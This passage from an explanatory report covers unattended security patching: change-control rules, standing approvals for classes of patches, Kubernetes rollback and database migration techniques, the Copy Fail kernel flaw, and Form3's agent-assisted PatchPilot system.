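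For most patches these two sets of advice don't conflict, because one is about automatic updaters, which install what a vendor has released, and the other, the joint guidance, restricts agents that choose their own steps. It also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, since they may carry less risk than an agent. The shop can follow both by having a fixed pipeline install library updates and using the agent only for drafting.

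The advice does conflict when only an agent can produce the patch in time. Suppose attackers are using a flaw in the shop's own code on a Saturday night. No vendor will release an update, and an agent could write a repair within the hour, but a service that takes card payments is not low-risk. Putting reversibility ahead of efficiency doesn't resolve the conflict, because deploying quickly would improve security as well as efficiency.

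The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber-defence guide comes closer to an answer. It limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", which a release of a stateless service can be. It also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", where "state-changing" probably means having lasting effects. Every release changes the state of production in some sense, so a literal reading would rule out all unattended patching, and an action that changed nothing would not need to be reversible. Whether the shop's Saturday repair could go out unattended would then depend on whether it touched the order records and whether somebody had approved that kind of repair beforehand.

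### What change-control rules require

Some organisations have to follow change-control rules whatever their own sorting shows. Because the shop takes cards, it must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. For every change in production, the shop's procedures must include:

- the reason for the change and a description of it
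- a record of its effect on security
- documented approval by authorised parties
- tests showing that it does not harm security
- a procedure for dealing with failure and returning to a secure state

Assessors pick recent changes and trace them back to these records. The standard also requires separate roles for production and for the environments where developers build and test, so that only reviewed and approved changes go out. It recommends that approvers know enough to understand a change's impact, which a manager approving forty library updates may not. Critical patches must be installed within a month of release. That deadline is loose by today's norms, so PCI DSS alone gives the shop little reason to skip approval.

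The last item in the list is awkward for a security patch, because restoring the old image also restores the flaw. The shop may also have to switch off the vulnerable feature to return to a secure state.

PCI DSS does not specify whether one approval can cover many changes, but the PCI Security Standards Council's AI guidance addresses this, using patching as its example. A responsible person must authorise the use of AI to install patches. After a suitable risk analysis, that authorisation can range from "blanket-level approval" to separate approval for each system. However, an AI system may not give management approval itself, and software should not run the whole process of creating and deploying code without a person involved. An agent that writes, tests and releases its own patches would therefore go against the guidance, even with blanket approval. The council describes these principles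 as guidance only, so an assessor could still take a stricter view of the standard.

US federal systems follow NIST's catalogue of security controls. The control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review proposed changes of those types, approve or reject them with security and privacy in mind, and keep records. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* applies the same wording to cloud providers. NIST's commentary, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, includes vulnerability repairs among the changes covered and names change advisory boards as one way to review them. NIST did not change the control when it last revised the catalogue in August 2025, according to the revision note to its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

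Under the first step, an organisation could declare that routine image rebuilds are not a controlled type, and no one would have to review them. That would satisfy the control's wording but remove the records and the impact analysis. It is more defensible to keep rebuilds as a controlled type and approve them as a class, although the control's text does not mention class approval.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 9, a firm must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to its systems in a controlled way. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds that those who approve a change must be independent of those who request and implement it. A bank could hardly meet this requirement with an agent that approves its own patches. Firms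 must also have a fall-back procedure for changes that fail. In an emergency, they may document, reassess and approve a patch after installing it. Like the American control, these rules do not explicitly permit or forbid approving a whole class of changes. However, Article 9 calls for an approach based on risk assessment, which gives a bank some grounds for arguing that it may approve a class.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places its duties on manufacturers, so it does not require the shop to install anything unattended. Where applicable, manufacturers must ship products with automatic security updates switched on, and must let users opt out or postpone an update. The act's recitals exclude from this requirement products for professional networks where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The act may help unattended patching by requiring manufacturers to release security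 updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. A patch should then contain fewer unrelated changes that could break something. As adopted in 2024, most of the act applies from December 2027.

### Approving a class once

Long before AI agents, IT departments could satisfy change-control rules without a meeting for every change. They used what ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, calls a standard change. A person approves the procedure for a low-risk, well-understood change once, and staff or software can then carry it out repeatedly.

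The Department for Work and Pensions has similar rules for patches. Teams must automate patching wherever possible, and a patch "becomes approved once testing has been concluded satisfactorily". People have approved the rule and the tests, and passing the tests then approves each patch. For containers, the approval must cover the complete image, not just the updated package, which addresses the risk that a build picks up code nobody reviewed. Teams must normally release in stages but may skip this for emergency patches. That exception is risky because a patch written in a hurry is more likely than most to be bad.

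A standing approval needs to describe precisely which changes it covers, because a description like "routine security updates" would let almost anything through. The shop's approval for libraries might cover updates to the order service that change only the last part of a library's version number, with no change to the database or the service's permissions. It would name the tests that must pass, the maximum number of copies that can change at once, an owner and an end date, perhaps six months away. The pipeline has to check these conditions itself and send any update that doesn't meet them to a person. Microsoft similarly recommends recording the level of autonomy, the reasons for it, the points where a person steps in and the schedule for review.

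Writing down the ordinary procedure also helps in emergencies. NCSC New Zealand's *Critical Controls* says of patching in general that a team with clear steps for standard releases will find it easier to handle an unexpected patch.

When an unattended change fails, it can be unclear who is responsible, because nobody approved that particular patch. The PCI Security Standards Council says that AI systems cannot take on responsibility, and that a single person must ultimately answer for what a system does, even where a large team runs it. Under the joint Australian Signals Directorate guidance, organisations should likewise assign responsibility for errors clearly and set out legal accountability in their policies.

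The owner of the standing approval should normally answer for a failure, but what they answer for depends on what went wrong. If a library update within the agreed limits makes the order records unreadable, the owner should have to explain why the class included updates that could affect stored data. If the pipeline released an update outside the limits, the fault lies with whoever maintains the pipeline, although the owner still has to make sure that someone repairs the damage. This is fair only if the owner can suspend the class at any time and receives regular reports of the updates released under it, which rules out someone who approved the class but has since changed jobs.

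### Earning and losing unattended status

At first, a person can approve every release in a class of patches while the pipeline records what it would have done alone. The shop then counts failures, including patches the reviewer stopped, because those would have reached customers without review. This also gives a first estimate of the share of harmful patches that a reviewer catches, which was missing from the earlier cost comparison. If six patches are harmful and the reviewer stopped two of them, the estimate is a third, though six cases are too few to be sure.

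A clean record proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose a class has had 300 releases without a failure. If each release has a chance p of failing, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a class of changes fails in 1% of releases, the chance of 300 clean releases in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A shop with that record can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as three divided by the number of clean releases.

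| Releases without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Time needed at two releases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 weeks |
| 100 | 3% | About a year |
| 300 | 1% | About 3 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 29 years |

With one failure in 300 releases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the damage. If a harmful patch costs $20,000, the average loss is $200 per release, which the shop might accept to avoid waiting. If it costs $2 million, the average loss is $20,000. To bring that down to $200, the shop would need to show a failure rate of 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean releases. No shop will ever have that many database upgrades. The record comes last among the five questions because a good record can't make up for a change that nobody can undo.

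The calculation also assumes that the releases are independent, which they often aren't. If the shop rebuilt its base image three times and released each rebuild to a hundred services without a failure, it would have 300 clean releases but only three different changes. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The count should also restart when whatever produces the patches changes substantially, for instance when the agent gets a new AI model. Unnoticed failures also make any record look better than it is.

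The joint Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends widening an agent's autonomy step by step and reducing it again in response to failures, but sets no thresholds. Four or more failures in a hundred releases would be a better trigger for withdrawing autonomy than a single failure. A class of changes with a true failure rate of 1% would reach four failures less than 2% of the time, but it has a 63% chance of at least one, so a single-failure rule would soon remove autonomy from almost every class.

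The owner should suspend a class at once after a single failure, though, if a rollback leaves damage behind or customers notice a fault before the alarms go off. Such a failure shows that the team was wrong about being able to undo the change or about how soon it would detect a fault, and a person should approve the class's patches until the team has corrected the mistake. Smaller failures still need an explanation. NIST added a control in 2025 that calls for a review of the cause when a software update fails, and the review may show that only part of the class is at fault. If all the failures came from one library, the team can remove that library from the class and let the rest continue unattended.

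## Preparing an environment in which a patch can be undone

Before an organisation lets any class of patches deploy unattended, it must be able to undo their effects and have measured how long that takes. Kubernetes' undo command helps only if the old image still exists and the nodes have room to start it. The old version must also be able to read any data the new version wrote, and nothing may reinstall the bad version afterwards.

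### Keeping the old version available

Kubernetes' record of an old version contains the name of an image and the settings to run it with, but the image itself is in the registry. If the record names the image by tag and somebody has since moved the tag, a rollback may start a different image from the one that used to work. Configuration files should therefore identify each image by its digest. The tag can stay beside the digest for human readers, because Kubernetes uses only the digest to fetch an image when both are present.

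Developers don't know the digest until they have published the image, so a tool has to fill it in. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* demonstrates several such tools. One of them can look up the digest and deploy the image in a single command, but Google Cloud advises against this in production because the tag may have moved since the decision to deploy. It recommends writing the configuration in one step and applying it in another, which also lets the pipeline test the exact image named in the file.

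An image pinned by digest never changes, so the shop also needs a way to update the pin when a patch comes out. Chainguard, which sells container images, uses a bot that looks up the digest a tag currently points to, edits the file and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change. If the new image turns out to be bad after merging, staff revert the edit and deploy the old digest. On its next run, the bot will propose the bad image again if the tag still points to it. A person would probably notice, but a pipeline that merges automatically could redeploy the image it had just removed, so it needs a list of rejected digests.

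The configuration files belong in version control, a store such as Git that records each change to a file and can reverse it. A program applies the files from there to production, which neither engineers nor agents edit directly. Reverting a file can also restore network rules and other settings that Kubernetes' undo command does not change.

The two ways of rolling back can conflict. If an engineer runs the undo command during an outage, the file in version control still names the bad image, and the program will reinstall it when it next applies the file. Applying a file also overwrites a number of copies that somebody set by hand, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The team should normally roll back by reverting the file. If that is too slow in an emergency, the engineer has to suspend the program before running the undo command.

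Kubernetes keeps ten old versions, which cover five weeks at two releases a week but only ten days if the team rebuilds its image every night. The registry must keep the matching images for at least as long. Many teams delete old images automatically to save space. A rule that deletes untagged images can remove one needed for a rollback, because an image can lose its only tag when somebody moves that tag to a newer image. If a node cannot fetch the image, the rollback stalls and the faulty version keeps serving customers while Kubernetes retries at growing intervals of up to five minutes.

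Nodes keep copies of images they have fetched, but the shop shouldn't rely on them. A new node has none. Recent versions of Kubernetes also fetch a private image again by default if the registry password has changed, even when the node holds a copy.

### Kubernetes' defaults and spare capacity

A rollback in Kubernetes is another gradual replacement of containers, so the same settings control both directions. Kubernetes gives these defaults:

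| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions kept | 10 | Setting it to 0 makes rollback impossible |
| Extra copies during an update | 25%, rounded up | The nodes need room for them |
| Copies that may be missing | 25%, rounded down | Capacity can fall by this much |
| Time a new copy must stay ready before it counts as available | 0 seconds | A copy that crashes soon after starting can still replace a good one |
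| Time without progress before Kubernetes reports a stall | 600 seconds | Kubernetes reports the stall and does nothing else |

A service with more copies than the shop's three can lose capacity when a new image fails to start. With a hundred copies, Kubernetes could remove 25 old containers, try to start 50 new ones, and get stuck with 75 working. Allowing no copies to be missing during the update prevents this, as long as there is room for extra ones.

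When a rollout has stalled for ten minutes, Kubernetes marks it as having failed to progress and keeps retrying, but does not restore the previous version. A stalled security patch is easy to overlook because the old containers still serve customers, but the vulnerability remains open. The pipeline must therefore check the rollout's status and either roll back or alert someone. A short script can do this, since the status command returns an error code once the ten-minute deadline has passed.

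Kubernetes cannot roll back a paused rollout until it is resumed, and it does not check the ten-minute deadline during the pause. A safety program that pauses a rollout in response to an alarm therefore has to resume it before rolling it back.

Rolling back also takes spare capacity. If all three copies must stay available, the shop needs room for a fourth container before it can remove a faulty one, and a full quota will stall the rollback as it would an update. Containers that are shutting down also use memory, on top of the 25% allowance. Updating all forty services at once after a base image rebuild would require room for at least forty extra containers, while updating one service at a time needs only one or two.

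The swap also takes time. If each container needs 40 seconds to become ready, replacing three of them one after another takes about two minutes.

### Blue-green deployment

Blue-green deployment shortens the switch between versions by keeping both running. *Blue Green Deployment* (Fowler, 2010) describes two production environments that are as similar as possible. Customers use the blue one while the team tests the new version in the green one. A router then sends all requests to green, and if something goes wrong, the team switches the router back. Each release also tests the switch that the team would use if a whole environment failed.

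On Kubernetes, a team can do this with Argo Rollouts, an add-on that releases new versions in steps. According to Argo Rollouts' *BlueGreen Deployment Strategy*, the software starts a full set of new containers, runs any checks the team has defined, and redirects traffic to the new set. By default, it does not wait for a person to approve the switch. After the switch, it runs any further checks and sends traffic back to the old containers if one fails.

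By default, Argo Rollouts starts removing the old containers 30 seconds after a successful switch, which leaves little time for a quick rollback. If the shop's alarm takes five minutes to go off, the old containers will be gone and the rollback will have to start new ones. The team can set a longer delay, but Argo Rollouts cancels any checks still running when the delay ends. The delay should therefore be longer than both the checks and the time a fault usually takes to show up.

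The drawback is that the shop needs room for six containers instead of three for as long as it wants to be able to switch back. The two environments' settings can also diverge. arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software architecture, lists this as one way the method fails. A release passes its checks in an idle environment whose settings no longer match production, then breaks under real traffic.

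A router controls only incoming requests. If the green containers also take jobs from a queue, they may start processing real orders before the switch, while the team believes it is still testing. The shop has to keep them off the live queue until the switch.

Switching back doesn't undo transactions that green has already handled, either. Fowler suggests sending transactions to both environments, or running the new version in read-only mode for a while before it accepts changes. If the shop sent transactions to both, it would need to take great care not to charge customers twice. In read-only mode, customers could browse but not buy.

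### What remains after the old image returns

Many effects of a release are outside the container, and each needs its own preparation:

| What remains | Trouble after a rollback | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten records | The old program cannot read them | Teach the old program the new format first |
| Changes to the database's tables and columns | The old program asks for a column that no longer exists | Keep the old column until no version needs it |
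| Messages waiting in a queue | The old program fails on them or retries endlessly | Put a version number in each message and set aside unreadable ones |
| Cached results | Customers still see prices that the faulty version calculated | Keep separate cache entries for each version |
| Replaced passwords and keys | The old settings may contain a password that no longer works | Store secrets outside the image and its settings |
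| Emails and payments | Customers have received the emails and paid the money | Delay them, or prepare corrections and refunds |

The shop can't unsend an email, but it can hold confirmations for ten minutes and delete the wrong ones if an alarm goes off in time. It can also reserve the money on a customer's card at checkout and collect it only when the goods ship. Both measures give the shop time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible.

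Payments need a further precaution because, after a rollback, the old version may charge an order again if the new version had charged it but not yet marked it as paid. If both versions send the same unique reference for an order's payment, the payment provider can reject the second charge.

### Amazon's two-phase method

Sandeep Pokkunuri, an engineer at Amazon, writes that the most common reason the company's teams cannot roll back is a change in the format of stored data or of messages between servers. For example, a new version may start compressing the data it saves. The old version can't decompress that data, so it can't read it after a rollback. Servers still running the old version may even fail during the release.

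Amazon's solution is to split such a change into two releases. Pokkunuri gives the example of a service that needs to change its data storage format from XML to JSON.

The first release, Prepare, lets every server read both XML and JSON, but the servers keep writing XML. The team can roll this release back safely because no JSON exists yet. In the second release, Activate, the servers start writing JSON. If the team rolls that release back, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read the JSON already written.

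The method works only if every server has completed the first phase. Deployment tools often report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so a server can miss Prepare unnoticed and then fail when it reads its first JSON record. Pokkunuri therefore checked every server at the end of each phase when he coordinated such a change for Amazon's DynamoDB database.

Once Activate is out, the team can't roll back past Prepare, because the version before it reads only XML. Amazon usually waits a few days between the two releases to be sure it won't need that version again. Servers must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten every old record.

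Some risky changes look trivial. In another of Pokkunuri's examples, servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if none arrives in time. A developer changes the interval to ten seconds. During the release, servers still running the old version disconnect from those running the new one. This patch changes one number and touches neither tests nor stored data, so it would skip review under a rule that exempted very small agent-written patches. Amazon would first release a version that tolerates a ten-second gap, then lengthen the interval.

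A new version can add a field in one phase instead of two if the old program keeps fields it doesn't recognise when it updates a record.

For security patches, waiting a few days between phases could use up all of CISA's three-day deadline for the most urgent flaws. Most security patches don't change a data format, and the shop should not bundle them with changes that do. When a patch does require a new format, the shop may have to switch off the vulnerable feature until both phases are complete.

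### Renaming a database column in steps

The equivalent method for databases is called expand and contract. A team adds the new structure beside the old one, moves the programs to it, and then removes the old structure. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) divides the work into six phases, using the example of splitting a name column in two. The phases also work for a simple rename.

Suppose the shop wants to rename the column `addr` in its orders table to `delivery_address`. If it did this with one command, every container still running the old program would ask for `addr` and get an error. Rolling back would only start more containers with the same problem. In steps, with the original program as version 1, the change looks like this:

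| Step | Is it safe to return to the previous version? | Does version 1 still run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `delivery_address` column | Yes, since the program hasn't changed | Yes, it ignores the new column |
| 2. Release version 2, which writes both columns and reads `addr` | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Copy existing addresses into the new column | Yes | Yes, but the shop must later copy any address it writes |
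| 4. Release version 3, which reads `delivery_address` and writes both | Yes | Yes, with the same later copying |
| 5. Let `addr` be empty and release version 4, which uses only `delivery_address` | Yes | No, it finds no address on new orders |
| 6. Delete `addr` | No, version 3 still tries to write to it | No, it gets an error |

After step 4, the shop should go back to version 1 only through version 2. If versions 1 and 3 ran at the same time, version 1 would save a corrected address in a column that version 3 doesn't read, and the parcel might go to the old address.

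Microsoft's sample code for the copying in step 3 copies a thousand rows at a time, to avoid locking the table, and fills only rows where a new column is empty. That could miss some corrected addresses. A customer might place an order through version 2, which fills both columns, and then correct the address through a container still running version 1, which changes only `addr`. The new column would still hold the old address, so the code would skip that row. The shop should wait until the last version 1 container has gone and then copy every row where the two columns differ.

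A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes, could keep the columns equal whichever version wrote the address. Microsoft generally prefers to synchronise columns in the application, where developers can see the code and remove it later, but accepts triggers when several applications write to the same table. Running two versions of one program side by side is much like that, so a trigger seems the better choice if the shop expects to need version 1 again. Xata's *pgroll*, an open-source tool for PostgreSQL databases, automates much of the work by serving the old and new table definitions at the same time.

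Step 5 can fail if the database requires every order to have a value in `addr`, because version 4 no longer supplies one. When a reader pointed this out in a comment on his Microsoft article, Jerry Nixon agreed and suggested letting the column be empty instead of filling it with a default value, which could hide programs that still depend on it. Sales reports and scheduled jobs that use the column are easy to forget. Nixon advises looking for their queries in the database's logs before deleting the column, and warns that blocking access to see what breaks would cause an outage.

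Deleting a database column may break even a program that never uses it. GitLab's developer guide *Avoiding downtime in migrations* explains that the company's programs load the list of columns when they start and keep using that list. GitLab therefore spreads a deletion over three releases. The first adds an instruction to ignore the column, the second deletes the column, and the third removes the instruction.

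A rename is relatively easy to undo because both columns hold the same information. After step 6, the shop could still recreate `addr` by copying the addresses back, although this might take hours on a large table. Going back can lose data sooner if the new structure holds information that the old one can't store. *Using the expand and contract pattern for schema changes*, a guide from the database tool maker Prisma, places the first danger at the point where programs start reading from the new structure. In its example, a city moves its playground records into a new table with a column for size, which the old table lacks.

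The shop could deploy the first five steps without human approval if each has passed a rehearsal and enough time has gone by since the previous step. A person should approve the deletion. None of the steps should share a release with a security patch, because undoing the patch would then undo the step as well. Fowler similarly recommends changing the database separately from the application and checking that everything works between the two changes.

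The ten versions that Kubernetes saves may still include version 1 long after the shop has deleted `addr`. Kubernetes has no record of which versions can read the current data, so it will start version 1 on request. The pipeline should record the oldest safe version and block rollbacks to anything earlier.

### How upgrades fail

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, 2021) provides the best evidence on how often incompatible versions cause trouble. It studies 123 failures that happened only during upgrades, taken from the public bug reports of eight widely used open-source systems that store data or coordinate work across many machines. Of the 123, 82 came from the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS.

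In 63% of the failures, the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data they shared. Stored data accounted for 60% of these incompatibilities and messages between machines for the other 40%. Incompatible messages cause problems only while both versions are running, so a blue-green switch may avoid some of them if the two sets of containers don't exchange messages. Incompatible stored data can cause a failure even if the old version stops before the new one starts. Another third of the failures came from the upgrade procedure conflicting with normal work, such as a program no longer waiting for a machine that took more than 30 seconds to restart.

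These percentages do not show how often upgrades fail, because the researchers did not count successful upgrades. They also left out ordinary bugs in the new version, so 63% is not the share of all bad patches that involve incompatible data. The sample will also have missed cases where an operator went back to the old version without filing a report. The systems studied resemble the shop's database and queue more than its order service.

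About two-thirds of the failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general. At least six, or 5%, occurred even between bug-fix releases of the same minor version, the kind of update that the shop's standing approval would let through.

More encouragingly for testing, Zhang and colleagues found that every failure could be reproduced with three machines or fewer, and that nearly 90% did not depend on timing. They estimated that the systems' existing tests could trigger more than 70% of the failures if developers ran them during an upgrade. But *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, reports that the tool built on that idea could trigger only a third of them. Han and colleagues' own tool generates new tests and found 15 previously unknown incompatibilities in current versions of Cassandra, HDFS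 and the database HBase, four of which lost or corrupted data.

Han and colleagues describe an older Cassandra bug that a simple test with a few tidy records would have missed. The program didn't crash, but after an upgrade, a request for one row of a table returned two. This happened only if someone had deleted the table's last column and the row ended exactly at the boundary of a storage block.

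### Rehearsing the rollback

A rehearsal should therefore use realistic data, including old and odd records, and check the answers as well as whether the program runs. Amazon calls its version upgrade-downgrade testing. The shop could do it as follows:

1. Start the old version in a test environment with several containers and a disguised copy of real orders.
2. Upgrade about half the containers and let both versions work on the same orders.
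3. Finish the upgrade. Create new orders, change old ones, and leave some messages waiting in the queue.
4. Start a clock and roll back by the method the shop would use in production.
5. Use the old version to read and change every kind of record the new version wrote, and to process the waiting messages.
6. Stop the clock when all of this works. Record the time taken and anything the old version could not read.

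Amazon continues each stage until every function and scheduled job has run at least once. In a talk on the SOSP study, asatarin (2022) recommended running mixed versions for as long as possible, because a longer period is more likely to expose a bug. In production, the shop would want to keep that period short for the same reason.

The test environment must also replace containers the way production does. Pokkunuri recalls two releases that passed their tests and then caused problems. In one case each test service had only one server, and in the other the team updated all the test servers at once to save time, so the old and new versions never ran together during testing. Amazon now tests each service on several servers, with the same deployment settings as in production.

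The rehearsal measures how long recovery takes. arc42 gives under 60 seconds as an example target for switching traffic back. If the shop's alarm takes five minutes to go off and its rollback takes two, a pricing fault could affect up to 70 orders at 600 orders an hour. The team should plan around the slowest of several rehearsals, since a rollback during a busy period will probably take longer than one on a quiet test system.

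A test environment can use a test payment account to count charges, though it can't show whether customers would forgive a wrong email. If, after a rollback, the old version charges an order that the new version had already charged, the release isn't ready to be deployed without human sign-off, even if all the records are readable.

When a change fails the rehearsal, Amazon's engineers can typically split it into two changes that are each safe to release and roll back. The shop would then rehearse each one separately.

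## Producing the patch

The right way to produce a patch depends on where the flaw is. A vulnerability notice may name only the affected software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. The shop's image could contain one copy of OpenSSL from the base image and another inside a program that the build downloads, and each copy would need a different repair.

### Finding where the flaw is

A scanner lists the packages in an image and compares their versions with a database of known vulnerabilities. A person or program then has to trace each vulnerable package back to whatever put it there. This is often a line in the Dockerfile, the text file of instructions for building the image.

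| Where the flaw is | What has to change | Who usually supplies the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the base image | The base image, or the packages installed on top of it | The publisher of the base image or its Linux distribution |
| Application library | The version in the dependency list | The library's maintainers |
| Program downloaded during the build | The download address in the Dockerfile | The program's publisher |
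| The shop's own code | The source code | The shop's developers, or an agent |
| The node's kernel | The node | The Linux distribution or cloud provider |

Base-image packages are easy to miss because the Dockerfile names the base image but not the hundreds of packages inside it. Johner (2026) points out in *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access and Then Tried to Sleep* that, for downloaded programs, a tool may find a version number in the download address but be unable to act on it. A downloaded program may also have a vulnerable library compiled into it. Go programs, for example, normally carry their own copy of Go's standard library. Updating the operating system's packages doesn't change that copy, so the publisher has to rebuild the program.

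This kind of scan doesn't cover two of the five locations. The shop's own code has no entry in a vulnerability database, so finding a flaw there takes a tool that analyses source code. The kernel isn't covered because it isn't in the image.

### Copy Fail and the shared kernel

On 29 April 2026, researchers at the security company Theori disclosed a Linux kernel flaw they called Copy Fail. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory so that programs can read them quickly. According to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a mistake in one of the kernel's encryption modules lets an ordinary user overwrite four bytes in the copy of any file that user can read. An attacker can use this to alter a program that runs with administrator rights, run it, and take over the machine. Theori's demonstration script is 732 bytes long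 and works on many Linux distributions released since 2017.

The altered copy never reaches the disk, so a check of the stored files finds nothing wrong. The image's digest would still match.

Containers on the same node share the kernel and its in-memory copies of files, so someone who had broken into the order service could use Copy Fail to take over the node and every other container on it. Nobody had published an exploit for this kind of takeover when the flaw became public, according to *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026), an article from the makers of Ubuntu. But Google Cloud warned, in a bulletin about a similar flaw found soon afterwards, that containers are not a robust security boundary.

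If the shop had rebuilt all forty images, every new container would still have started on the same vulnerable kernel, and every image scan would have found no vulnerabilities. Only a change to the node helps. Waight's *Apply Copy Fail and DirtyFrag CVE mitigations at-scale* gives users of Microsoft's Kubernetes service two options: upgrade the node's image, or run a container on each node to apply a temporary safeguard.

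Automatic updates did only part of the job. Ubuntu installs security updates every 24 hours by default, but Stanescu notes that a new kernel takes effect only after a reboot. A node could therefore have the patched kernel on its disk and still be running the old one. A pipeline that checks only which packages a node has installed would report it as fixed, so the pipeline should check the version of the running kernel. (SUSE, another Linux distributor, also issued live patches, which repair a kernel while it is running.)

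Some cloud customers got the repair without having to approve it or do any work. Thalassa Cloud's *CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* (2026) says that clusters with scheduled upgrades would receive it in their next maintenance window. Other customers had to wait for their provider. *Container Apps nodes running outdated kernel (6.6.130.1-3)* (Rieder, 2026), posted on Microsoft's support forum on 30 May, reported that nodes in Microsoft's managed container service were still vulnerable more than three weeks after the company had released the patched kernel. Rieder, who works for Microsoft, asked when the nodes would get the update and whether there was a way to force their replacement.

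For a few days after Theori announced the flaw, many organisations had no patch to approve. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) gives the dates. Kernel developers added the fix to the public source code on 1 April, four weeks before the announcement. A ready-made attack module appeared on the day of the announcement, CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 1 May, and Red Hat released its first patched product on 4 May. Until then, its customers could only use a safeguard such as disabling the faulty part of the kernel at startup. Ubuntu sent out a similar safeguard as an ordinary package update on the first day. This carried some risk, because a program that relied on the disabled kernel module might not have a fallback.

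### Rebuilds, bots and backports

The shop can choose among several methods for patching flaws inside the image. Methods that cover more kinds of flaw generally make changes that are harder to predict.

| Method | What it can repair | How predictable it is | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled rebuild | Packages in the base image | The steps are fixed, but the new contents vary | Anything held at a fixed version |
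| Dependency bot | Versions listed in files it can read | High | Other changes that the new version makes necessary |
| Direct patching of an image | Mainly operating-system packages | High | The Dockerfile, which still produces the old image |
| Backported fix | The one flaw, in the version already in use | High if the fix is small | Any flaw that nobody has backported |
| Agent | Potentially any of these, and the shop's own code | Low | Varies from one attempt to the next |

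A scheduled rebuild reruns the same Dockerfile, perhaps every night, and picks up whatever the base image's publisher has fixed since the last build. The build tool has to fetch a fresh base image and rerun the installation steps, or it may reuse old layers and produce the same image with a new date. A base image pinned by digest also stays the same until someone updates the pin. The method depends on the publisher releasing fixes quickly. Docker (2025) describes patching its hardened base images, which it sells on their security, within 24 hours.

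Dependency bots such as Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot read the files in which a project lists its dependencies. When a newer version comes out, the bot edits the file and opens a pull request, which a team can let merge automatically if the tests pass. Johner complains that the bots patch only what is in those files. This is not entirely true of Renovate, which teams can configure to find version numbers in other places, but even then the bot only replaces one version with another.

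That often isn't enough. In Johner's example, a project moves to a newer version of the Go language, which requires a newer linter, a program that checks code for bad style and likely mistakes. The new linter has new rules, so code that used to pass now fails. The bot has already opened its pull request, and an engineer has to fix the rest. TechTarget describes an early preview in which GitHub tried combining the two approaches, using an AI model to repair code that Dependabot's upgrades had broken.

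Copacetic replaces vulnerable files in an image without rebuilding it or needing the Dockerfile, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. This is useful when the shop runs an image from a supplier who is slow to update it. The patched image is a new image with its own digest, so the shop can test it and roll it back like any other. For images the shop builds itself, Copacetic is best as a stopgap, because the next ordinary build will bring back the vulnerable files unless someone has also updated the components the Dockerfile uses.

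Linux distributions routinely backport fixes, which means taking a fix from a new version of the software and applying it to an old one. Ubuntu released its fix for Copy Fail in separate builds for kernel versions 4.15, 5.4, 5.15, 6.8 and 6.17, so operators didn't have to move to a new kernel series to get it. Backported fixes suit unattended deployment because they include few unrelated changes. But someone has to adapt the fix to each old version, and small library projects rarely have people to do that.

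Agents can do this adapting, and can also follow a chain of changes that a dependency bot can't handle. For a base-image rebuild or a simple version change, an agent adds uncertainty and cost for little benefit. The shop should use one when the fixed methods have failed or don't cover the flaw.

### PatchPilot at Form3

Form3, a payments company, built a roughly similar system called PatchPilot. AI Engineer's *Moritz Johner* describes Johner as a staff engineer there who helped develop the system, which repairs vulnerabilities across thousands of repositories. An ordinary Go program controls the whole process and calls an AI agent for the parts that need judgement.

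The controller starts with the images that Form3 ships to its customers. It scans them and works out which repository builds each one. Without this link, the scan would show that an image was vulnerable but not where to repair it. The rest of the process goes as follows:

1. The controller writes a list of the images and the vulnerabilities in each, copies the repository into a working directory, and adds a prompt of about 2,000 words.
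2. The agent edits the files. Its instructions are to make the smallest change that removes the listed vulnerabilities, moving to the version that fixes each flaw and not to the newest one.
3. The agent builds the image from the edited files and scans it again.
4. The controller looks through the changes for rubbish, such as empty files or compiled programs left behind by mistake.
5. The controller commits the changes, opens a pull request and waits for the project's tests.
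6. If the tests pass, the controller notifies the team. If they fail, it calls the agent again with the test logs and returns to step 4.
7. After a set number of failed attempts, the controller hands the problem to a person.

A good patch can fail a test because of a network timeout or because the test fails at random. The right response is then to rerun the tests without changing anything. It is hard to write rules that distinguish these failures from those caused by a bad patch, and making that distinction is one of the main things Form3 uses the agent for.

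Johner showed one patch from production. The agent had moved the image to a newer Go base image, which Dependabot could have done. It also removed the version pins on two encryption packages in the Dockerfile, because it noticed that the new base image already contained fixed versions. Johner said he would probably have missed this.

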